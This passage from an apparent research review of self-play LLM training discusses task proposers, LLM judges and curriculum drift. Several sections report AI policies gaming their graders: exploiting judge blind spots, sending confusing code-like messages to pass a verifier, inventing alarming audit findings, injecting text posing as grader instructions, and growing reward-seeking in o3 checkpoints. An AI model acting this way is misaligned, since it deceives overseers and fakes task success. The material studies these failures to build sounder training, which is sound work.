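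*CompassPlay* (2026) steers a coding proposer with just 32 mathematics problems, which the proposer never sees. The proposer gets a higher reward when training on its task changes the policy's weights in a direction close to the one that would improve the policy's predictions of the 32 worked solutions. Compared with a reward for difficulty alone, this raised average accuracy by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 points in mathematics over three runs each, although every practice task was a coding task.

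The method can encourage copying when the proposer sees the problem that sets its reward. In an experiment on the theorems of Bailey and colleagues, *CompassPlay* showed the proposer a theorem that the policy had already proved and rewarded proposals whose training effect was similar to that of the proof. By round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies of the theorem shown. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced that share to below 0.5%. Self-Guided Self-Play is better protected against copying because its proposer sees only unproved theorems. The policy will probably fail to prove a copy of one, and the proposer then earns no reward.

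### Human examples and documents

Outside material can also enter the loop as examples or source texts. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents R-Few, built for mathematics and general reasoning. Before writing a question, its proposer receives zero to five examples from a pool of human-labelled questions. The pool holds 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 items from the web.

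*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses 20,000 documents without prepared questions. The proposer reads a passage, writes a question about it and takes the answer from the text. The policy answers without seeing the passage, so the two roles have different information even though one model plays both. The proposer's reward is highest when half of the policy's answers are correct.

Yu and colleagues compared both systems with R-Zero, a similar loop that uses no human data, and with General-Reasoner, which trains on all of WebInstruct. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks, for two sizes of the same base model:

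| Training | Outside material | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

At either model size, most of R-Few's gain comes from the loop without human data, and outside material added 1.4 to 3.0 points. In a *SPICE* test of the smaller model, on a slightly different set of benchmarks, the score similarly rose from 35.8% to 40.7% without documents and to 43.9% with them. These closed loops did improve their models, so the argument for outside material has to depend on what happens later in training. Yu and colleagues report that R-Zero reached a plateau sooner than R-Few and that its questions became very long,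 while R-Few's stayed stable in length and variety.

Some of R-Few's advantage may come from the policy practising on good questions, not just from better proposals. The human questions guide the proposer but also go into the policy's own training, with extra weight, and no run tested either use alone. The policy's reward on generated questions is still based on self-consistency, so the human examples improve those questions but don't check the answers that get rewarded.

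SPICE's documents are a better source of answers, but the model itself has to extract them. If it misreads a passage or writes a question with several defensible answers, the reward is based on the wrong answer. The documents still helped more than a stronger proposer did. The 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 44.9% with the full SPICE system and 43.0% when a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions without documents.

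Whoever chooses the material also influences what the model gets good at. SPICE averaged 53.4% on mathematics and 29.8% on general reasoning with only mathematical documents, and 44.4% and 37.0% with only general documents. Yu and colleagues see such control as an advantage. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, objects that R-Few biases the proposer toward the topics people happened to select and keeps it dependent on labelled data. Mishra's alternative sorts about 12,500 existing mathematics problems into 128 groups by meaning and rewards the proposer more for questions in groups it has rarely visited. This removes the human examples from the proposer's prompt, but the existing problems still determine what the groups cover.

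### What could serve as targets for a computer-use agent

Software manuals are the closest desktop equivalent of SPICE's documents. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) gives a model one section of a manual, including its pictures, and asks for up to two practice tasks that leave a visible result on the screen. The proposer can learn about unfamiliar functions from a manual. But manuals usually explain how to do something without supplying the finished file, so the system still needs a checker or judge to decide whether an attempt worked.

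A manual also gives little information about which tasks matter to users. *EE-MCP* (2026) generates new desktop tasks to target gaps in the agent's performance, but the pipeline is fully automatic, so no outside list of goals determines which gaps are worth fixing. The counterpart of Bailey and colleagues' theorems would be a collection of real jobs that the agent can't yet do, such as reconciling two workbooks and emailing a summary of the differences. The proposer could then write a simpler task on matching rows between two sheets. Any job used this way can no longer serve as a held-out test.

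Such targets take a lot of work to prepare if each needs a trusted checker. Wang's experts managed three to five tasks a day by hand. At that rate, 3,323 targets would take between 660 and 1,100 working days, the 146 in GASP about 30 to 50, and the 32 in CompassPlay about 6 to 11. CompassPlay also needs worked solutions, which for a desktop agent would mean recorded demonstrations.

A stronger agent could provide some of those demonstrations. *SWE-growth* (2026) tried this in software repair, with a frozen outside teacher. After 12 training steps on the teacher's solutions, the policy sometimes solved three of five tasks on which all its earlier attempts had failed. Five tasks is a tiny sample, but the result shows how outside help can make a task usable for training when the policy's own attempts give no signal.

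A developer could avoid building checkers by collecting only the instructions and letting a model judge the attempts. Using unsolved targets to guide practice then becomes unreliable, because the system stops writing practice tasks for a target once the judge accepts an attempt at it. The most accurate judge that Sun and colleagues tested accepts 11% of failed attempts. If its errors were independent, eight failed attempts at one target would have a 61% chance of producing at least one false success, and most of the hardest targets would drop off the list after a single round. If the judge is strict, impossible requests stay on the list, and the system keeps writing practice tasks for something no agent can do. Before training, Bailey and colleagues filtered out theorems that appeared to be false, and a list of desktop jobs would need a similar check.

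## Whether agents learn to exploit a judge's errors

The four views disagree first about what kind of errors judges make. Defenders of a fixed judge treat the errors as random noise, while those who retrain the judge expect the policy to find and exploit them. Each side is right about the errors it has in mind, so settling the dispute requires knowing which kind real judges make and whether a policy can find those errors during training.

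### How a rare error becomes a habit

In the spreadsheet example, a judge that accepts 5% of failures may do so at random or because it always accepts half-sorted tables, which make up one failure in twenty. Suppose it recognises every real success and the policy succeeds in 5% of its attempts. GRPO's average advantages, worked out here for a large group of attempts, then depend on the kind of error:

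| | Random errors | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of half-sorted tables accepted | 5% | 100% |
| Average advantage of a half-sorted table | −0.16 | +3.04 |
| Average advantage of a real success | +3.04 | +3.04 |

If the judge's errors are random, a half-sorted table that passes once will usually fail the next time, so training discourages half-sorting on average. But if the judge has a blind spot for half-sorted tables, they always earn the same reward as fully sorted ones.

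*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for what happens next. In each batch, a behaviour gains

log-weight = learning constant × frequency × average advantage

Once a behaviour has doubled in frequency, it gains twice as fast, as long as its advantage holds. This doesn't require the policy to have any representation of what the judge is or how it works. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked internal features of a model during GRPO on school mathematics problems and found that a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction it moved. That comparison covered only three features, and the size of the change was harder to predict.

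### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A blind spot matters only if the policy stumbles on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction and tested it on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Their judges are language models that compare the policy's answer with a reference answer. They listed 14 kinds of worthless response that such judges sometimes accept, including near-empty answers, bare claims to be correct and text posing as an instruction to the grader. For each kind they calculated, before training,

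**exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts**

With 256 responses per step, a flaw that appears in 4% of them and that the judge misses half the time has an exposure of about five wrongly rewarded responses per step.

Lyu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced these flaws in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, so they planted them by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers with some replaced by flawed ones. They then trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, using the judge as the only reward, while a hidden program checked the answers. The policy came to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two.

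The judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge scored 97.9% on the policy's ordinary answers, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that judge was fine-tuned from scored 93.3%, and a policy exploited it in only one of three runs. Ordinary answers contain hardly any of the flaws that a policy learns to produce when it exploits a judge, so testing on them can't show how the judge would handle those flaws.

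Every exploit occurred on the hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight tries, and none on the easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Few attempts at the hard problems earn a reward, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on an easy one. This supports the case for gating, since a gate that excludes tasks far beyond the policy also removes those where an exploit gains the largest advantage. However, the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

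Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one flaw outright. When they blocked the flaw that had dominated the original run, the policy switched to another, and the first exploit came only 10 or 20 steps later. In some runs, a second flaw that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first.

The main weakness of this study is that it planted flawed answers in the fine-tuning examples, where they made up about a quarter of the total in the main runs. Six further runs planted only two flaws, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure again correctly predicted the first exploit every time. But three control runs without planting showed no exploitation. In the main runs, exploits took hold only after the policy had collected at least 234 rewards for them. At the rate it produces flawed answers without planting, the policy would have needed more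 than 8,000 steps to collect that many, even from a judge that accepted every flawed answer. A defender of fixed judges could fairly conclude that many blind spots are harmless because the policy won't learn to exploit them in a run of ordinary length.

That defence is weaker on the desktop, where the errors that fool a judge look much more like ordinary failures. A weak agent often stops too early and reports that it has finished, and Sun and colleagues found that judges rely heavily on such reports. If one attempt in ten ended this way and the judge accepted half of those, a batch of 96 desktop attempts, the size of a round in *RLAnything*, would have an exposure of about 5 without any planting. The lowest exposure that led to an exploit in the main mathematics runs was 1.92. The threshold may well differ for desktop agents, but nobody has measured it.

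### Other exploits during training

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that nobody had planted. Its agents use tools to operate a simulated phone with apps such as messages, contacts and a calendar. People listed the state-changing actions each task requires, and the judge, which the paper calls a verifier, matches the agent's actions against this list. It compares fixed items such as an email's identifier exactly, and uses a language model to check whether free text, such as a message's wording, is equivalent.

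When the team used this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy learned to exploit it on search tasks. A search task requires only one state-changing action, the final message to the user, so the verdict depends almost entirely on how the language model reads that message. The policy learned to send elaborate, code-like text with no meaningful answer, which confused the language model into accepting it. Froger and colleagues added a task-independent check on the message's style, and in follow-up experiments the exploit stopped and no new one appeared. They give no exploit rates from before or after the change, so it is unclear how widespread the exploit was or how long the repaired verifier was tested.

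On 450 human-labelled attempts, the verifier agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model given all the criteria in one prompt. These figures imply that the plain language model accepted about a third of the failures and the verifier fewer than 1%. But the attempts came from agents running the benchmark, so the test measures how well the verifier handles ordinary mistakes, not how well it would handle a policy trained on its verdicts.

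The closest training evidence for a judge that looks at images comes from robotics. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using a vision-language model to judge success from video. Over five runs, the judge's reward rose, but the arm never completed the task. The judge tended to signal success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the object, and the policy learned to collect those rewards.

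Their remedy keeps the judge fixed. Before training, a second model rewrites the judge's instructions and tests each version on clips from a few demonstrations, usually three to ten. The score for a version is

share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

so avoiding false positives counts a hundred times as much as recognising successes. Policies trained with the rewritten instructions did better on both simulated and real robots. In a narrow task with a known failure, then, careful calibration at the start can be enough. A desktop loop changes its tasks as it goes, and a few demonstrations can't cover them all.

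Exploits can also come from what an agent writes about its own work. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. Two rewards that scored each investigation separately failed because the policy learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same target were more robust. *ZeroGUI* had addressed the same risk in desktop tasks by withholding the agent's text from the judge. Comparing attempts might also help in desktop tasks, but a comparison would still rank one attempt best even if all of them had failed.

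### Better judges, tested without training

An obvious remedy is to build a judge with very few false positives. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one for web tasks, called the Universal Verifier. It first writes a list of success criteria from the task alone, because a model that writes and applies criteria in a single step tends to tailor them to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to every criterion and examines the most relevant ones for each. Evidence from the screenshots overrides the agent's claims. A separate pass checks for unwanted side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.

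Rosset and colleagues compared it with two existing judges on two sets of attempts labelled by people. The internal set has 140 attempts, and the other has 106, labelled by outside annotators hired through Browserbase. The term in brackets is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

| Judge | Model | Failures accepted, internal set | Failures accepted, outside set | Successes rejected, outside set | Bracket, outside set |
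|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 12% | 0.28 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 18% | 0.54 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 12% | 0.48 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 29% | 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 31% | 0.61 |

If errors were only noise, the Universal Verifier would be a small improvement on the WebVoyager judge with the same model, since their brackets are 0.61 and 0.54. If policies exploit errors, the improvement is much larger, because the Universal Verifier accepts less than a third as many failures, but it also rejects nearly a third of real successes. The 1% figure is probably too favourable, because the team refined the judge on the internal set over 32 rounds of experiments.

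On the outside set, the Universal Verifier agreed with the human labels about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Its Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. After reading the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some may have deferred to a confident explanation, but the direction of the changes suggests that the annotators, too, had judged some failed attempts successful.

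The study also compared benchmarks' own judges with the Universal Verifier on a weaker and a stronger agent. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of live websites, the benchmark's judge accepted 23% of the attempts that the Universal Verifier had marked as failures for Fara-7B, a small agent, and 49% for GPT-5. Much of this gap could come from the Universal Verifier's own strictness rather than from stronger agents failing more convincingly. If its error rates on the outside set apply here, about 40% of the GPT-5 attempts it marked as failures were actually successes, compared with about 5% of Fara-7B's.

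None of these tests trained a policy against the judge. They also contain few failures, roughly 60 in the internal set and 90 in the outside one. An error that the judge makes on one failure in 500 would probably not appear in either set, but it would occur repeatedly in a long training run.

### A general habit of pleasing the grader

Each exploit so far has been a specific behaviour that happened to earn a high reward. A policy might also learn the more general skill of working out what the judge rewards and producing it. That would undercut the reassuring part of the mathematics result, because such a policy could find a blind spot by reasoning about the judge rather than by chance.

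It is hard to observe whether an agent has learned to exploit a judge's errors, because a model that seeks the grader's reward and one that serves the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other stated that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

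The models were checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was far more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. A milder test with harmless choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, gave a similar result. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers during training, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's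 preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model, which suggests that learning particular exploits can strengthen a general tendency to favor the grader's preferences.

The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model family, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce the habit.

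The training itself might explain the difference between the two cases. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant however rare it was at the start.

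Suppose a shortcut that works in only one program starts out 100 times as common as a general habit of doing whatever the grader scores highly, and a full training run in that program would add 10 to the log-weight of either. The shortcut stays 100 times as common. If the same run is instead spread over ten programs, each with its own equally common shortcut, each shortcut gets a tenth of the training and gains 1, while the habit gains 10 because it is rewarded in every program. The habit ends up about 80 times as common as any one of the shortcuts.

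This is a problem for loops that reward proposers for varied tasks, as Mishra's method for preventing curriculum collapse does. Variety should weaken exploits that depend on one program, but it may strengthen any that work on every task. How much it strengthens them probably depends on the judge. A single prompted model that grades every task has the same weaknesses on all of them, such as a tendency to accept confident reports. Executable checkers differ from task to task, so an exploit for one rarely works on another, although a policy that had learned to look for the checker's script would still do so on new tasks. No experiment has varied the range of proposed tasks and the type of judge together.

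### A test for screen-based judges

The training runs that show clear exploitation are in mathematics, phone tools, robotics and model auditing. For judges that read computer screens, the evidence is mostly from accuracy tests. The main exception is the training run by Xue and colleagues, in which people checked 96 attempts per round and found no sign of an exploit.

Two training runs on desktop tasks with executable checkers could show whether agents learn to exploit a screen-based judge's errors. In the first run, the judge supplies every reward, and the checkers only record true success, hidden from the policy. In the second, the checkers supply the rewards, with random errors added at the judge's measured rates. If the judge's errors act as random noise, both policies should reach similar true success rates. If the first policy learns to exploit them, its true success rate should fall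 behind the second's while its success rate as scored by the judge keeps rising.

A rising false positive rate would not by itself show that the agent had learned to exploit the judge, because an improving agent's failures may come closer to success and be harder to spot. The same judge should therefore also grade failures from the second run, taken when both policies succeed equally often. If it accepts more failures from the policy it trained, near misses are unlikely to explain the difference. Detecting a difference between false positive rates of 10% and 15% would take about 700 failures from each run. At the 47 minutes per attempt that *OSReward* needed, labelling all 1,400 by hand would take nearly 1,100 hours, so the experiment is practical only where checkers already exist.

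## What task proposers drift toward

The four views also disagree about how a proposer goes wrong. Those who rely on a gate worry most about broken tasks, and those who favour outside material worry about repeated ones. A proposer could also drift toward tasks that are too easy, needlessly hard, or leniently graded by the judge. Any of these can happen, depending largely on how the proposer is rewarded.

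### Three ways to reward a proposer

The reward for a proposed task usually depends on p, the share of the policy's attempts that the judge accepts. A reward of p favors tasks on which the policy succeeds, 1 − p favors tasks on which it fails, and p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5, favors tasks of medium difficulty.

None of these formulas contains the true success rate. Since p equals the false positive rate plus the bracketed term times the true success rate, it depends on both the judge's errors and the task's difficulty. The table applies the three rewards to five tasks. On the clear tasks, the judge accepts 5% of failures and rejects 10% of successes.

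| Task | True success | Reward p | Reward 1 − p | Reward p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | 90% | 0.815 | 0.185 | 0.151 |
| Clear, medium difficulty | 50% | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.249 |
| Clear but impossible | 0% | 0.050 | 0.950 | 0.048 |
| Impossible and vague, judge accepts half | 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Impossible, judge has a blind spot and accepts 95% | 0% | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.048 |

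Whether a proposer is rewarded for the policy's success or its failure, the task with the highest reward is one that nobody can complete. A reward for success favours easy tasks, but it favours impossible tasks even more if the judge wrongly marks them as complete. A reward for failure favours tasks that are clearly impossible. The known cases of drift under a reward for failure roughly fit this pattern. The ungated proposer of Pu and colleagues drifted toward ambiguous programs, and the proposer in Self-Guided Self-Play drifted toward convoluted theorems when no Guide scored its work.

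Developers who pay for failure often add a safeguard, which is to pay nothing when every attempt fails. This works if the judge is a proof checker, but a judge with false positives weakens it, because one wrongly accepted attempt makes an impossible task look merely hard. With eight attempts and independent errors, the average reward becomes

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

With Claude Opus 4.8 as judge, which has an 11% false positive rate, an impossible task earns the proposer an average reward of 0.50, and a clear task that the policy completes half the time earns 0.49. The reward peaks at 0.65, when the judge accepts about 26% of attempts. The proposer can reach that peak with a hard but possible task, or with an impossible one that the judge wrongly accepts more often than usual. At the 30% false positive rate Claude had on difficult attempts, an impossible task would earn 0.64.

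### Why a 50% target rewards coin tosses

Under p(1 − p), the impossible, vague task scores higher than the clear one, but by less than 0.001. That margin is far too small to make a proposer favor vague tasks by itself, but it means the score doesn't discourage them either.

As the policy improves, the vague task starts to earn noticeably more than the clear one. Once the policy completes the clear task 90% of the time, that task earns 0.151, while the vague one still earns 0.250 as long as its verdicts remain random. To keep earning the same reward, a proposer has to make its clear tasks harder, but not its vague ones. If the verdict instead depends on something the policy can learn, such as writing a confident final report, the policy soon passes nearly every time and the vague task earns almost no reward. Random errors may therefore be the kind that keeps a proposer writing vague tasks,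 even though defenders of a fixed judge consider them fairly harmless to the policy.

A validity check can separate proposals that p(1 − p) scores equally. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a self-play system for questions about videos, uses a scaled version of p(1 − p) but gives no reward to proposals that fail such a check. Other papers change what the reward measures. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which trains a model to use tools on questions about images, argues that a reward for uncertainty measures only how confused the policy is. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards a proposer of reasoning problems for disagreement between several policies rather than one policy's uncertainty. An ambiguous question could just as easily make several policies disagree, so this change alone may not keep such questions out.

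It is also unclear whether aiming for a 50% solve rate helps. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) replaced the proposer's reward in the coding system from *Absolute Zero* (2025) with one that peaks at that rate, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. Program execution supplied the correct answers, so the experiment tested the choice of difficulty without the problem of unreliable verdicts.

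### When a lenient judge sets the difficulty

Many computer-use systems prompt their proposer without training it, so it has no reward to maximise. If its instructions include pass rates based on the judge's verdicts, the judge's errors can still skew the tasks it proposes, as could happen in ACuRL.

*RLAnything* makes tasks harder when the pass rate exceeds 80% and easier when it falls below 20%, using executable checkers to measure success. A system without checkers would have to apply these limits to a model's verdicts. If Claude Opus 4.8 were the judge, with its average error rates, the measured pass rate would reach 80% when the true success rate was 86%. With Qwen3-VL-30B, it would reach 80% when the true success rate was only 57%, so the tasks would become harder too soon.

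The same leniency then prevents the system from correcting the difficulty. Even if the policy fails every harder task, Qwen3-VL-30B accepts 54% of the failures, so the pass rate never falls below 20% and the system never makes the tasks easier. The policy is left with tasks it cannot do, and its only rewards are false positives.

A very strict judge causes the opposite problem. The Universal Verifier rejected 31% of real successes on its outside test set, so even a perfect agent would have a pass rate of 69% and would never receive harder tasks. A developer can avoid both problems by measuring the judge's error rates and setting the limits accordingly, though the rates may change as the tasks do. Human checks found few false positives among the attempts ACuRL's judge accepted, so leniency probably did not affect its curriculum much.

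### R-Zero

The most closely studied case of a drifting proposer comes from mathematics. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with a base model and no tasks or answers. They trained one copy of the model as the proposer and another as the policy, in alternating phases:

1. The proposer writes questions, and the policy answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct.
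2. The proposer learns from a reward that is highest when half of the ten answers agree.
3. The updated proposer writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree.
4. The policy trains on the remaining questions, with the most common answer as the answer key.

If a is the share of answers that match the most common one, then

**proposer's reward = 1 − 2|a − ½| − repetition penalty**

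with a minimum of zero. The penalty is the share of the current batch that uses similar wording. Like p(1 − p), the reward peaks at one half, but it measures agreement instead of a judge's verdicts. If a question has two reasonable readings and five answers follow each, a is ½ and the question earns the full reward. A clear question that the policy gets right half the time earns the same.

Over the first three rounds of the loop, a 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1, but in the fourth it fell to 46.5. Larger models peaked later than smaller ones; a model with only 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues also found that the answer key got worse. On 200 questions per round, the share of its answers that matched GPT-4o's fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. This comparison treats GPT-4o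 as always correct and assumes that every question has a correct answer.

### Questions without a right answer

*Questioning the Questions*, whose authors include R-Zero's lead author, checked whether the questions could be answered. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, assessed 200 questions from each of five rounds. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

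The agreement filter made this worse. Only 27.64% of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to improve quality, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous. But the filter also removes questions on which nearly all answers agree, and those are probably the clearest. It keeps the middle range, where vague questions and questions of medium difficulty have similar levels of agreement. The filter was still useful overall in R-Zero's own tests, where removing it lowered the mathematics average from 49.1 to 47.4.

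The types of error match what the reward formula predicts. Of 1,317 invalid questions that passed the filter over the five rounds, 29% contradicted themselves, 28% had no solution, 24% were ambiguous and 14% lacked necessary information. More than half were therefore impossible to solve, but they entered training because the policy's answers agreed often enough.

*Questioning the Questions* tested whether such questions do harm by training the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions included the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original version. In the second version, GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them while keeping the topic and roughly the same difficulty. The model averaged 49.91 on seven benchmarks after training on the repaired set and 46.54 after training on the original. It scored 46.17 before training, so the invalid questions cancelled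 nearly all the benefit of training. Some of the difference may be because a stronger model rewrote 40% of the questions. A third run without the 507 questions would show how much the model gains just from avoiding them.

Invalid questions explain only part of the decline. When the experiment continued to ten rounds, R-Zero's share of valid questions recovered slightly, to 49.0%, but its benchmark average fell to 34.60. By then the most common answer was right on only 2% of the valid questions, so the policy was training on wrong answers even when the question was valid. A better proposer alone could not have corrected those answers. The proposer and the self-consistency reward had both failed, and each round's policy supplied the answers for the next round.

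### The same question in new words

R-Zero's proposer also generated repetitive questions. In a sample of 200 filtered questions from the fifth round, the three largest types made up 59.5%. Questions counted as one type if they had the same mathematical setup and asked for the same thing. In a separate count of training questions, the share of the five largest types rose from 17% in the first round to 69% in the fifth.

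The repetition penalty failed because it compares wording and so split the largest question type into 22 clusters. That type must have made up at least a fifth of the sample, so counting it as one cluster would have given each question a penalty of about 0.2 or more. Dividing a fifth of the batch evenly among 22 clusters gives a penalty of about 0.01 per question, compared with a maximum reward of 1.

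This reward encourages a proposer to repeat itself. Once it finds a template on which about half of the answers agree, it can change a number and receive nearly the same reward again. As in the early self-play experiments of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, no term in the formula rewards more varied tasks.

Mishra calls this narrowing "curriculum collapse." Mishra measured it using the 128 groups of mathematics problems from Prism, an alternative to R-Zero. The base model's questions fell into 89 groups. After training with R-Zero, the proposer's questions fell into only 65, and one group held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average. Almost all of those asked for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

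Repeated questions can also be unsolvable. One of the five examples Mishra prints from that group is to find the smallest n such that xⁿ + 1 is divisible by x² + x + 1. No such n exists, because the roots of x² + x + 1 are cube roots of 1, and no power of a cube root of 1 equals −1. A proposer that changes the details of a template without checking the result will produce some impossible questions.

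A developer who watches only the rewards can miss all of this. In Liu, Qi and colleagues' runs of Absolute Zero, rewards could improve steadily while the tasks' learnable information fluctuated.

### Teaching the policy to reject questions

*Questioning the Questions* proposes a modified loop called R-Quest, in which the policy learns to return "INVALID" for flawed questions before self-play begins. It trains on 1,943 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled, all from earlier R-Zero runs. The policy gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection, and -0.5 for rejecting a valid question. The penalty discourages it from rejecting every difficult question.

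During self-play, the policy first gives nine opinions on whether each proposed question is valid. The proposer's reward then depends on the result:

- If more than half of the nine reject the question, the reward is ½ minus the share that reject it, which is negative.
- If the question passes but repeats another one, the reward is zero.
- If it passes and is new, the reward is the smaller of a and 1 − a, which is at most ½.

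This stops vague questions from earning the same reward as clear ones, provided the policy recognises the vague ones. A question rejected in seven of the nine opinions earns −0.28, even if the policy's answers to it would have split evenly. The validity check also filters the questions that the policy trains on.

A frozen copy of the base model checks each question for repetition by comparing it with eight others drawn at random from the batch. A single match makes the question a repeat. If a type makes up a share s of the batch, a question of that type passes with probability about (1 − s)⁸, which is 43% when s is 10% and 6% when s is 30%. Only rare types therefore keep most of their reward.

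R-Quest's average on the seven benchmarks reached 51.92 in the tenth round, when R-Zero's had fallen to 34.60. R-Quest scored higher in every round than R-Zero did in its best. From the fourth round on, GPT-5.6-Sol rated 94.5% to 97.5% of R-Quest's questions as valid. GPT-5.6-Sol had also labelled the examples that taught the policy to recognise flaws, so the proposer may partly have learned to satisfy that model's particular standards. The benchmark scores don't depend on those standards, so they are better evidence that the questions improved.

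In a validity check on 297 held-out questions, the tenth-round policy rejected 86% of the invalid ones, but the reported figures imply that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. Losing valid questions matters little when the proposer can easily write thousands more. It would matter more if each task needed its own software environment and checker.

The validity judge also needed continued training. With a frozen judge, the best mathematics average was 49.93, compared with 51.64 for the full system over the same five rounds and 50.27 with no validity check. A frozen judge was no better than no check in mathematics, but it helped slightly on coding and general reasoning. These results support refreshing the judge, but the refreshing relied on outside labels, because 10% of each round's training data came from the set labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol.

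### What counts as a new task

Three other methods try to stop R-Zero's proposer from repeating itself, and each defines repetition differently. For example, one question might give the number of heads and legs in a group of chickens and rabbits, while another gives the number of vehicles and wheels in a group of cars and motorcycles. Comparing their wording would classify them as different, although the same two equations solve both.

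*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding model to turn each question into a short program that solves it, with names such as "rabbits" replaced by neutral symbols. The proposer loses reward if the program resembles others from the current batch or any earlier round. *OCNR* (2026) trains a detector on the policy's internal representations of questions it has already practised, and rewards questions that the detector does not recognise. Prism relies on its bonus for rarely visited groups.

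The scores in the table come from *Questioning the Questions*, which ran four of the five methods on the same 4-billion-parameter model. Each score is the method's best average over five rounds. R-Quest appears without its validity check so that the comparison is between definitions of novelty.

| Method | A question is a repeat if | Compared with | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | its wording is similar | the current batch | 49.10 |
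| OCNR | the policy represents it like questions it has practised | past training questions | 49.57 |
| R-Diverse | a similar program solves it | the current batch and all earlier rounds | 49.82 |
| R-Quest, novelty only | it has the same setup and asks for the same thing | eight questions from the current batch | 50.27 |
| Prism | its topic group is already crowded | running counts across rounds | not tested |

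The methods finish within 1.2 points of each other, so the choice of definition has little effect on the best score. R-Quest with only its validity check reached 51.02, higher than any method that addresses only repetition.

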